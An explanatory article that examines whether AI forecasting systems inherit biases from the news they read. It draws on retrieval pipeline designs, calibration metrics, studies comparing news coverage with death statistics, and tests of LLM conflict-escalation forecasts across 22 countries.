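# Do AI forecasters inherit the attention and framing biases of the news they read?

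## How news could bias an AI forecaster

An AI forecaster is a language model, alone or inside a larger system, that gives probabilities for future events, such as a 30% chance that a ceasefire holds until June. Language models learn from large amounts of text, including news. Most AI forecasters also search the news before they answer, because the questions concern events after the model's training ends.

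News is a skewed record of the world because editors favor events that are unusual, recent or alarming, and many outlets have political sympathies. A reader who estimated the risk of a plane crash by counting headlines would greatly overestimate it. AI forecasters that read news might make the same sort of mistake, but this is hard to establish. Even when a forecast is wrong in the direction that news bias would push it, the error may have a cause unrelated to news.

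### From a question to a probability

Many systems follow the design in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper's dataset includes the question of whether SpaceX's Starship rocket will lift off before 1 May 2023. The system answers such a question in six steps.

1. A model writes search queries. Some restate the question and others come from sub-questions, so that a question about an election also turns up articles on campaign money and the economy.
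2. The system sends the queries to news search services and keeps only articles from before the forecast date.
3. A cheaper model (GPT-3.5-Turbo) reads the title and first 250 words of each article and rates its relevance. The system drops the low scorers.
4. The same cheap model summarises the rest with the question in view. The forecasting model receives 15 summaries, the most relevant first.
5. The forecasting model restates the question, argues for yes and for no, weighs the arguments and gives a first number. Then it checks that number for over- or underconfidence and against past frequencies.
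6. The system collects six answers, three from GPT-4 and three from a version of GPT-4 with extra training on successful forecasts. It combines them with a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the extremes.

The date limit in step 2 matters because researchers usually test on questions whose answers they already know, and one later article can reveal the answer. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found that the publication dates in their archive of 17.4 million articles ran from 1995 to 2029. They instead used the date the crawler collected each page.

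Newer systems follow a less strict order. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one that matches superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a standard benchmark. Several copies of a model search independently, each choosing its next query based on what the last one found. A supervising copy looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them, and a statistical correction adjusts the final number. The system that xAI built around its Grok model is simpler. According to *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), it makes eight independent forecasts, with at most six searches each, and takes their unweighted average.

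None of these steps checks whether the articles are a fair sample of events. A search for bank failures returns articles about banks in trouble, because outlets don't run stories about banks where nothing happened. The relevance filter may make this worse by keeping articles about the event in the question and discarding background that would show how rarely such events happen. Averaging the six answers cancels random differences between them, but it doesn't remove any bias they share from relying on the same 15 summaries.

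### The training route and the retrieval route

News can influence the final probability through training or retrieval. In training, the model learns from text long before anyone asks the question. In retrieval, the system fetches articles after someone asks it.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much news is in the text used to train AI models. It sorted 200 billion tokens (word fragments) of cleaned training text from the web archive Common Crawl by type of page. News articles made up 9.0%, and press releases and other organisational news another 3.4%. These figures leave out some pages where people may repeat news second-hand, such as comment sections, which made up 8.3%. Developers also filter their data for quality, and two common filters cut the share of news articles, one to 6.7% and the other to 3.9%. Some of the remaining news is a government's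 own account of events. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracts 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, a family of open training corpora.

A text's presence in the training data does not prove that it sways a forecast, and the closest evidence concerns political opinions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. It found 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of learning. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated strongly with those in the documents (0.88). Most base models, the text predictors that developers later turn into assistants, already showed this match. However, the study covered only eight issues, drew on web pages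 of all kinds rather than just news, and measured policy opinions rather than probability forecasts.

The retrieval route is easier to study because a researcher can ask the same model the same question with and without articles. The articles often help. In Halawi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's Brier score, a measure of forecast error, fell from 0.206 without news to 0.186 with it. The concern is that news could improve forecasts on average and still push certain kinds of forecast in the wrong direction.

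### Four distortions in the news

Attention bias is the mismatch between how often the news reports a kind of event and how often it happens. It can exist even if every article is accurate. Coverage of causes of death shows this bias, as does coverage of war. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, counted 0.29 English-language articles per recorded conflict event in Myanmar between 2020 and 2026, and 63.9 per event in Israel.

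Negativity bias is the tendency to report, or to weigh, bad news more heavily than good news of the same size. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting such biases, gives the example of an economy that lost 200,000 jobs in some sectors and gained 30,000 in others. A neutral report states both numbers and the net loss of 170,000, while a slanted one opens with a "catastrophic collapse" and adds the new jobs as a "modest" afterthought. A grim report of a grim event is biased only if its tone is more negative than the facts justify. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) attributes negativity bias partly to money, because readers click on negative stories far more often than on neutral or positive ones.

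Framing means presenting the same facts with a different emphasis, wording or tone. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study of forecasts about the war in Ukraine, contrasts "Despite Ukrainian resistance, Russia continues to advance" with "Despite Russian challenges, Ukraine holds", two statements that could describe the same week at the front.

Partisan slant is the selection or framing of news in a way that favours one political side. An American outlet shows this slant if it calls the estate tax a "death tax" or covers only the scandals of the party it opposes.

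### Measuring the size and direction of an error

Take four invented questions and three invented forecasters. An outcome of 1 means that the event happened.

| | Outcome | Alarmist | Optimist | Hedger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ceasefire collapses | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A bank fails | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A flood closes a port | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A government falls | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
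| **Brier score** | | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| **Expected calibration error** | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Average signed error** | | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

The base rate is how often events of a given kind happen, here two times in four, or 0.5. Real question sets tend to have lower base rates. Of the 500 questions that Lu and Zhang took from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, only 15% turned out to have the answer yes.

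The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, (1/*N*) Σ(*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast, *o* is the outcome and *N* is the number of questions. The Alarmist's differences are −0.1, −0.1, +0.5 and +0.5. Their squares are 0.01, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25, but that is easy to beat when most answers are no. On Lu and Zhang's questions, always answering with the base rate of 0.15 scores 0.127.

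Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 should happen. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. Forecasts are grouped into bins by probability, and each bin's gap is the absolute difference between its average forecast and the share of its events that happened. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) uses a version that compares a model's confidence with the accuracy of its answers. Both events that the Alarmist forecast at 0.9 happened, so the gap in that bin is 0.1. Neither of the two events forecast at 0.5 happened, so the gap there is 0.5. The expected calibration error is therefore 0.3. Four forecasts are far too few to judge calibration, but the calculation is the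 same for a larger set.

Signed error is the forecast minus the outcome. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measures directional bias as the average signed error. The Alarmist's average is (−0.1 − 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = +0.2, which is also the average forecast of 0.7 minus the base rate of 0.5. The Optimist's average is −0.2.

The Alarmist and the Optimist therefore have the same Brier score and the same calibration error, even though they lean in opposite directions. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) argue in *OptimismBench* that calibration measures in general have this problem, because a model with a given error could be uniformly optimistic, uniformly pessimistic or neither. A test for inherited news bias therefore needs to measure the direction of a forecaster's errors.

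The sign of the average error can mislead too. The Hedger stays too close to 0.5 on everything, and its errors cancel only because half the events happened. If none had happened, the same forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 would average 0.5 too high, and the Hedger would look like an alarmist. Real tests, with a base rate of 15%, are much closer to that case than to the one in the table.

### What would show inheritance

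If an AI forecaster inherits bias from the news, three things should be true: the news is distorted relative to an independent record of what happened, the forecasts err in the same direction as the news, and the error shrinks when researchers change the news but keep the model and question the same. Without the third, the first two could be a coincidence. Testing the third takes little more than a different set of articles when the forecaster retrieves its news. For bias from training data, the test would require a second model trained on different news, which is expensive, so the evidence tends to be indirect.

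Khandoga and colleagues come close to fully testing the retrieval route. They took 111 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where the price of a bet serves as a probability. Sixty-five were about whether one side in the Ukraine war would control a given place by a given date. Three models made forecasts first with only the market's description and price data, then with a price chart, English-language news, a war map and traders' comments added, and finally with Ukrainian military sources as well. The table shows how many percentage points the week-ahead forecasts were above the price the market then reached, so a positive number means the forecasts were too favourable to capture.

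| Model | Before any news | Added by the English material | Change after adding Ukrainian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 | +1.4 | −0.3 |

The first column of numbers corresponds to the training route and the second to the retrieval route, but only roughly, because the models could use a price from the start and the English bundle contained more than news.

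The evidence here supports the second condition fairly well. When the English material moved a forecast towards capture, the change was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. The market overestimated the chance of Russian captures by 3.5 points, so the errors against actual outcomes were probably larger than the table shows. The same kind of material did no comparable harm to forecasts on the 46 diplomatic questions, so a general tendency to answer yes is a less likely cause.

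The evidence for the first condition is weaker. The English collection contained no Ukrainian-language analysis, which is a gap in selection. But the researchers counted slanted phrases only in the models' written reasoning, not in the articles. In that reasoning, the "Russia continues to advance" pattern appeared 30 times and the opposite pattern six times.

The third condition has the weakest support. The correction was a few tenths of a point, and the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. The extra sources were also all Ukrainian, by design, and such a one-sided set might lower forecasts whether or not the English articles were slanted.

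### Rival explanations

Yes-bias is the tendency to assign too high a probability to whatever event the question names. It resembles what survey researchers call acquiescence, which *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as endorsing any assertion in a question regardless of its content. Forecasting questions often name the dramatic outcome (will the bank fail, will the town fall), so yes-bias and attention bias can push the forecast in the same direction. Not every model has a yes-bias, however. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. The prompt also matters. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), probabilities were consistently higher when the model had to write a rationale first.

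Post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, can also shift probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after post-training and found that Qwen models became less optimistic and Llama models more optimistic. Each pair shared the same pre-training, so news in the pre-training text cannot explain the change. Alur and colleagues think post-training is also the likely source of hedging, where a model gives 0.6 to an event that deserves 0.85. Like the Hedger, a model that does this gives rare events probabilities that are too high, which is easy to mistake for alarm.

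The model may instead just lack information. If its training text barely mentions a war, it may rely on general associations with the country, which can look like prejudice. Nemkova checked this by adding monthly counts of conflict events to the prompt to see whether the errors shrank. Missing information overlaps with attention bias, since thin coverage is one reason the model has so little to draw on. But adding plain facts should fix errors caused by missing information, while correcting for a slanted selection of news requires changing the selection.

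The rival explanation that is hardest to rule out is that AI forecasters learn a bias common to people in general. People also overrate vivid dangers, and they wrote most of the text that models learn from, on blogs and forums as well as in newspapers. Spiro put 568 questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro without giving them any news. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests that the models picked up human biases from their training data. The news may have carried those biases into the data, people may have absorbed them from the news and repeated them elsewhere, or they may have arisen independently of the news. These origins are hard to distinguish by testing a finished model, because each would lead to forecasts that are too high.

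## Causes of death: what is reported and what is common

Attention bias is easiest to measure for causes of death, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts deaths by cause independently of the news. Researchers can compare news coverage with those counts and measure the gap. It is harder to tell whether people or language models that take in the coverage misjudge how common each cause is.

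### How coverage compares with deaths

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares the causes of US deaths in 2023 with their coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. It includes the 12 leading causes plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, which together accounted for 76% of all deaths that year. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths from these causes but got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half of it.

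The mismatch for each cause is its share of coverage divided by its share of deaths. Cancer caused 27% of deaths and got 4.1% of New York Times coverage, so its ratio is 4.1 / 27, or 0.15. Terrorism caused 16 of about 2.35 million deaths, or 0.0007%. Our World in Data puts its ratio at 18,240, which implies that terrorism got about 12% of the coverage. The ratio for homicide was 43. Coverage of accidents was close to proportional, with 7.8% of deaths and 9.7% of coverage.

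The terrorism ratio is unstable because it is based on so few deaths. If 32 people had died and the coverage had stayed the same, the ratio would have halved. An article can also mention terrorism without reporting a death. The homicide ratio is smaller but more stable, since there are tens of thousands of homicides.

The three outlets were surprisingly alike. Fox News mentioned homicide slightly more often and the New York Times mentioned terrorism slightly more often, but all three differed far more from the death statistics than from each other. Giving an AI forecaster a mix of left-leaning and right-leaning sources might therefore reduce partisan slant but barely reduce attention bias.

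The same pattern appears in coverage from before 2023. Calvin Isch, a doctoral candidate at the University of Pennsylvania, searched 823,406 articles published by major US outlets between 1999 and 2020 for 14 causes of death. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*, heart disease got one article for every 323 deaths, while terrorism got 36 articles for every death, more than 11,000 times as much coverage per death. Articles about sensational risks also expressed more negative emotion, while those about chronic disease were more neutral, so negativity bias may add to attention bias here. Our World in Data also cites Isch's finding that real changes in death rates explain only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage, which means a sudden rise in stories about a danger is weak evidence that the danger has grown.

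The gap between coverage and deaths doesn't mean the newspapers made a mistake. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and a newspaper that reported this daily would keep repeating the same story. Our World in Data doesn't think coverage should match the death statistics exactly, and says its own articles don't either.

### Reporting bias in text

In most writing, people leave out what their readers already know and write about what they find interesting, and news is an extreme case. Word counts are therefore a poor guide to how often things happen. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called this mismatch reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times, and they found "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time".

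They also compared US crashes in 2006 with mentions of crashes in the same web text. The last column divides one by the other.

| | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text covers other years and countries, so the last column is useful only for comparing the rows. There were over 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash, but the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

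Text does contain indirect evidence about what is normal. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt", where the "but" implies that people who crash into trees usually get hurt. A language model might pick up on this even though a program that counts words would miss it, which is one reason to test models instead of assuming that they reproduce the word counts.

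In an early test, language models reflected how often things happen in real life less accurately than simple word counts did. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, had BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 complete phrases such as "The person is". BERT's most likely verb was "killed", at 7.5%, just ahead of "married". They then compared the models' scores for various actions and events with US statistics on their frequency, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. Raw word counts from the web scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77. RoBERTa, which was trained on web pages, overestimated newsworthy events such as being murdered or arrested. BERT overestimated dying, possibly because it was trained on Wikipedia, which has many entries on dead people.

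Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested whether models could tell likely events from unlikely ones. They gave five base models pairs of sentences that differed only in who did what to whom, and checked which version each model assigned the higher probability. When one version was impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher"), the largest model, MPT, chose correctly 97% of the time. When one version was merely unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny"), it chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 95% for people. GPT-2 scored 95% on the impossible events and 74% on the unlikely ones. The researchers suggest reporting bias as one possible explanation, because people write a lot about unlikely events and almost never about impossible ones. The models' success with impossible events may also have depended partly on familiar wording. *Not quite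 Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models could not reliably tell possible from impossible events when the possible event was unusual and its words were not closely associated.

Kauf and colleagues also found, however, that larger models did steadily better on the unlikely events. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects. Reporting bias arises here because people are more likely to mention an odd colour than a normal one. They concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

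All of these models are now old, and most of the tests measured how likely a model was to produce a given sentence, which is different from asking an assistant how many Americans are murdered each year. The results show that a model can pick up the skew in text, but they are a poor basis for predicting what a forecaster in late 2026 will do.

### Do people inherit the distortion?

For decades, the standard view was that people pick up the biases of the news they read. This view came mostly from one study, in which Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked Americans to estimate the yearly number of US deaths from 41 causes. People seemed to overestimate dramatic causes such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, and to underestimate less dramatic ones such as diabetes, stroke and heart disease. The newspapers they checked showed the same pattern. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide,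 but newspapers reported it 9.6 times as often. The study became a textbook example of the availability heuristic, the idea that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, points out that the 1978 team never statistically tested this pattern. They fitted a trend line to the estimates and looked at which causes fell above or below it. Pachur searched 816 articles for replications and found two that collected both people's estimates and a measure of media coverage, one from Germany and one from Switzerland. The three studies had 74, 45 and 85 participants.

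To make deaths, media coverage and people's estimates comparable, Pachur converted each to ranks. A cause's relative rank is the share of the other causes that fall below it. Suppose that tornadoes kill more people than 8 of the 40 other causes, but get more coverage than 28 of them. Their actual rank is 0.2 and their media rank is 0.7, so the media distortion is +0.5. The distortion in people's judgments is the rank of their estimates minus the actual rank. Pachur then classified the causes as dramatic or undramatic, using the descriptions in the original papers, and tested whether the dramatic ones had larger distortions after controlling for how common each cause was.

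Media coverage clearly favored dramatic causes of death. Across the three studies, they ranked 0.26 higher in coverage than undramatic causes that were equally common. In people's estimates, the difference was only 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.09. In Pachur's analysis, the estimates were about seven times more probable if drama made no difference than if it did. The original 1978 data showed an effect of drama on estimates, but the two later studies did not, and neither did most of the eight further datasets that had estimates but no measure of coverage.

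Pachur's explanation is that people keep track of where their examples come from. In all three studies, people's estimates rose with the number of deaths from each cause that they could recall among people they knew, even after he controlled for the true frequency. Media coverage predicted the estimates only in the 1978 study. People may remember a dozen news stories about tornadoes, but they seem to know that those stories are unrepresentative.

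This is good evidence against the textbook story, but it has some weak points. Ranks record only the order of the causes, so a person could overestimate homicide several times over without changing its rank. Pachur accepts that ranks can miss finer distortions. The samples were small, and he helped run both later studies. Like the 1978 team, he also classes several cancers as dramatic, even though cancer is one of the causes that newspapers neglect most today.

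Pachur's result is also about estimates of frequency, not fear. In a survey cited by Our World in Data, 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely got it. That may be because people in dangerous places follow crime news more closely. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said crime had risen since the year before, although it fell a lot over the whole period. Judging whether crime is rising is more like forecasting than estimating last year's deaths is, so Pachur's result may be too reassuring about forecasts.

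If Pachur is right, that also weakens one of the rival explanations for bias in AI forecasters, that they pick up mistaken beliefs people already hold. People could have sensible beliefs about how often murders happen and still write about murder far more than about diabetes. Few people would then hold the mistaken belief, so a model that overrated murder would have got the error from what people choose to write about. A language model also has no friends or relatives whose deaths it could count instead of relying on what people write.

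### What availability tests on language models measure

Several benchmarks test language models for the availability heuristic. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models 30,000 tests of 30 biases in business decisions. Each test has two versions that differ in one detail. In the availability tests, one version adds a recent example of the event in question. The bias score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. If a model says 60% without the example and 70% with it, the score is 10 / 70, or 0.14. GPT-4o averaged 0.13 on availability and 0.60 on anchoring, the pull of an incidental number in the question.

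This measures how strongly a model reacts to something in its prompt, not what it learned in training. A model trained on perfectly balanced data could still overreact to a new example. A model that had learned to greatly overestimate the murder rate could score zero by ignoring the example, because the overestimate would affect both of its answers equally. The test is more relevant to bias from retrieved news, but even there a shift isn't always an error, since a recent bank failure can be a real reason to expect another.

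Other tests have the same limitation. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) put the easily available information directly in the prompt for GPT-3.5. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) group availability with other effects of how information is presented, and score the group by whether a model's choice changes when the options swap places. The choice changed in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. These rates have nothing to do with how common anything is in the world.

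One older study, *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022), did look for errors caused by training data. It asked Codex, a model for writing code, for functions that add numbers and then square the result. Codex sometimes squared the numbers first and then added them, an order the researchers thought was more common in the code on GitHub. This approach suits the question about news, because the suspected cause is frequency in training and the prompt doesn't hint at the wrong answer. But the researchers didn't count the frequencies, and the errors were in code rather than forecasts.

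### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to compare a language model's estimates of death rates with both news coverage and official statistics. Shwartz and Choi come fairly close, but they used general web text and models that could only complete sentences.

The nearest recent work, *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026), is about crime. It asked seven models, from Llama-3.2-3B up to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4, to rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. All seven gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more recorded violent crime, so the ratings partly reflected real differences. In Chicago, race and crime overlap too closely to separate their effects, but in Los Angeles the models also rated neighbourhoods with a larger Hispanic population as less safe than crime and income would justify. This pattern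 remained after Nguyen and Lin accounted for how often each neighbourhood's name occurs in Dolma, an open collection of training text. They did not count how often the news links each neighbourhood with crime, so the models may have learned the stereotype from crime reporting, or from travel forums and property listings.

A direct test for causes of death would be cheap. A researcher could take the 41 causes from 1978, switch off search, and ask each model many times, in varied wording, how many Americans die of each cause in a year. The analysis would fit

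log(estimate) = *a* + *b* · log(deaths) + *c* · log(articles).

The equation uses logarithms because the numbers range from a handful of deaths to hundreds of thousands. A model whose estimates matched the statistics would have *b* = 1 and *c* = 0. If *c* were clearly above zero, the model would give higher estimates for causes with more coverage, even among causes that kill equally many people. Homicide and suicide provide a quick check. Suicide was more common in 1978 but got far less coverage, so a model that ranked causes by press attention would wrongly place homicide above it.

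A positive *c* would not prove that the news was responsible, because novels, films and forums also mention murder more than diabetes. With an open model, a researcher could count mentions of each cause of death in the training text, separately for news and for everything else, and see which count better predicts the errors. The two counts are probably correlated, so a firm answer might require a second model trained without news.

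### Why official statistics might protect a model

A good model has a decent chance of passing the simple version of this test. Its training text contains murder reports, but it also contains official tables, encyclopedia entries and health pages that list heart disease as the leading cause of death. It may also contain articles complaining that the news exaggerates murder. One sentence with the correct total is more useful than any number of individual stories, if the model draws on that sentence when asked. Doing so would roughly match what Pachur thinks people do when they set aside examples from the news.

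The protection depends on how often the statistic itself appears in the training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, an open model, through its training and found that the more often a fact occurred in the text, the more likely the model was to recall it. Thousands of pages repeat the national figure for heart disease, but very few give the number of people in their thirties who drowned in Ohio in a particular month. The model has to estimate a figure like that from whatever else it has learned, so news coverage can distort the answer more. The missing experiment should therefore include combinations of age, place and cause for which the CDC has figures but hardly any web page reports them.

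Forecasting questions are often more like the Ohio example than the heart disease one. A question might be whether an attack will kill at least ten people in a given country before June, or it might concern events, such as wars, that have no complete official count. A model could reproduce the national death statistics perfectly and still have to come up with its own rough base rate for such a question.

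## Armed conflict in 22 countries

Nemkova compared English-language coverage of 22 countries with a record of the violence in each, then asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o when the violence would get worse. Both models predicted worsening violence far too often for the countries with the least coverage per violent event, which is the opposite of what the simplest form of attention bias would produce.

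### The attention ratio

A country's attention ratio is its average monthly number of English-language news articles divided by its average monthly number of recorded conflict events. The articles come from GDELT, a database that indexes news from around the world. The events come from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a project that logs battles, attacks and protests. The ratio ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel, and was 1.02 in South Sudan, 4.21 in Ukraine and 12.12 in Iran.

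A high attention ratio doesn't always mean a lot of coverage. Because the number of events is the denominator, violent countries tend to have low ratios and peaceful countries high ones, so sorting countries by ratio partly sorts them by how violent they are. Ukraine got 1.1 million articles, the most of any country in the study, but its ratio is moderate because it also had the most events (266,664). Belarus has a ratio of 15.34 because it has almost no armed conflict, and Poland's ratio is high because of news about refugees from Ukraine.

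### Gaps in the conflict record

ACLED is less independent of the news than death certificates, because its staff rely partly on news reports. If no journalist or aid group hears of an attack, it may be missing from both the articles and ACLED's data. Nemkova argues that this makes the measured gap too small. If Myanmar had more events than ACLED recorded, for example, its true ratio would be even lower than 0.29.

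*Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of what goes unreported in other conflicts. In Guatemala between 1977 and 1995, newspapers under-reported rural violence, while human rights groups emphasised events with many victims. Events in which nobody dies are much more likely to go unreported. In Afghanistan, a comparison with military reports found that news-based death counts were fairly reliable but the locations of remote events were often vague. The reliability of the death counts is mildly reassuring for Nemkova's test, which is about deaths, though the comparison only covers events that made the news.

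Some events also reach the database late. Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's African data every Sunday for 11 months and noted when each event first appeared. More than half appeared within two weeks, but others took months. For the week of 17 June 2024, the database listed 445 events at the end of June and 870 by December. Deadlier events tended to appear sooner, as did events in democracies. An AI forecaster that looked up the latest figures could easily mistake a reporting delay for a lull in the fighting. Tests on past months mostly use the corrected figures, so they make conflict data look more useful than it would have been at the time.

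### Predicting escalation

Each of Nemkova's questions named a country and a 30-day period. The model had to predict whether deaths from armed conflict would exceed 130% of the recent rolling two-week baseline. It got no news, data or worked examples, so any knowledge of the country had to come from training.

Nemkova had 74 monthly cases for each country and tested the models on the latest 30, or 660 cases across the 22 countries, running from about September 2023 to February 2026. Most of these fall after December 2023, when Llama's training data ends according to *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026). The training data could not have included what happened in those later months, so Llama's forecasts for them had to rely on earlier information about each country.

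Deaths rose above the threshold in 132 of the 660 cases, or 20%. Nemkova divided the countries into three tiers by attention ratio.

| Tier | Attention ratio | Countries | Cases | Escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-covered | Up to 2 | Burkina Faso, Central African Republic, DR Congo, Myanmar, Somalia, South Sudan, Yemen | 210 | 53 (25%) |
| Mid-covered | 2 to 10 | Colombia, Ethiopia, Haiti, Lebanon, Mali, Mexico, Nigeria, Palestine, Sudan, Syria, Ukraine | 330 | 74 (22%) |
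| Over-covered | Above 10 | Belarus, Iran, Israel, Poland | 120 | 5 (4%) |

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of yes answers that were correct, and recall is the share of escalations that the model predicted. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. F1 doesn't count correct no answers, so a model that always answers no scores 0, even though it is right 80% of the time.

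Nemkova compared the models with some simple methods. One always predicts yes. Another predicts yes if deaths in the last 14 days were more than 1.3 times those in the 14 days before. The best was a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, using eleven features of recent violence, such as total deaths, the number of events and whether the trend was rising. Nemkova fitted it to the earlier months and did not give it the country as an input.

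| F1 score | Under-covered | Mid-covered | Over-covered | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

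Llama answered yes in all 210 under-covered cases, so it scored the same there as a forecaster that always answers yes. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 over-covered cases and missed the five escalations. *Invisible Conflicts*, which also tested these two models on 22 countries, reports a less extreme version of the same pattern, with a recall of 0.918 in under-covered countries and 0.231 in over-covered ones.

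### The same answer every month

Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting. The precision and recall figures for individual countries support this. They imply that Llama gave the same answer in all 30 months for 18 of the 22 countries. The answer was yes for 13 of them and no for five, including Lebanon and Colombia. GPT-4o gave the same answer every month for 14 countries, including Ethiopia, where it answered no even though deaths passed the threshold in 11 of the 30 months.

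The models seem to have answered the easier question of whether the country is at war. Myanmar was violent throughout, and both models forecast yes for all 30 months. But a country with constant heavy fighting also has a high baseline, and deaths in Myanmar exceeded the threshold in only three of those months.

Still, it is hard to see what else the models could have done. The prompt contained a country and a date, and for most of the dates the models had no relevant knowledge. A human expert cut off from all news since 2023 would also give much the same answer for June 2025 as for July 2025. The regression had far better information for this task, including the two-week baseline that deaths had to exceed. If the past two weeks were unusually quiet, the threshold is low and a return to normal is enough to pass it. The comparison shows that recent figures help predict escalation, but it can't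 show that a language model would fail to use them.

### Base rates and the direction of the error

GPT-4o's zero in the over-covered tier looks like the worst result in the table mostly because of the scoring. Only five of those 120 cases were escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel. Belarus and Poland, which have almost no armed conflict, had none. GPT-4o predicted no escalation every time and was right in 115 cases, or 96%. The regression caught all five escalations but also raised 17 false alarms, so it was right 86% of the time. Which of them did better depends on how much worse it is to miss an escalation than to raise a false alarm. Five escalations are too few to support a claim about how models treat well-covered countries.

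The base rate can't explain the rest of the pattern. Escalation was almost equally common in the under-covered and mid-covered tiers, but the models answered yes far more often in the under-covered tier. The shares of yes answers below also follow from Nemkova's precision and recall figures.

| Share of cases | Under-covered | Mid-covered | Over-covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation happened | 25% | 22% | 4% |
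| Llama-3.3-70B said yes | 100% | 64% | 29% |
| GPT-4o said yes | 69% | 39% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B said yes, with event counts | 33% | 29% | 29% |
| GPT-4o said yes, with event counts | 20% | 25% | 23% |

Without event counts, Llama predicted yes too often by 75 percentage points in the under-covered tier and 25 points in the over-covered tier. GPT-4o's excess was 44 points in the under-covered tier and slightly below zero in the over-covered tier. A general bias toward yes may have raised all of Llama's figures, but it would not explain why the excess was so much larger in under-covered countries.

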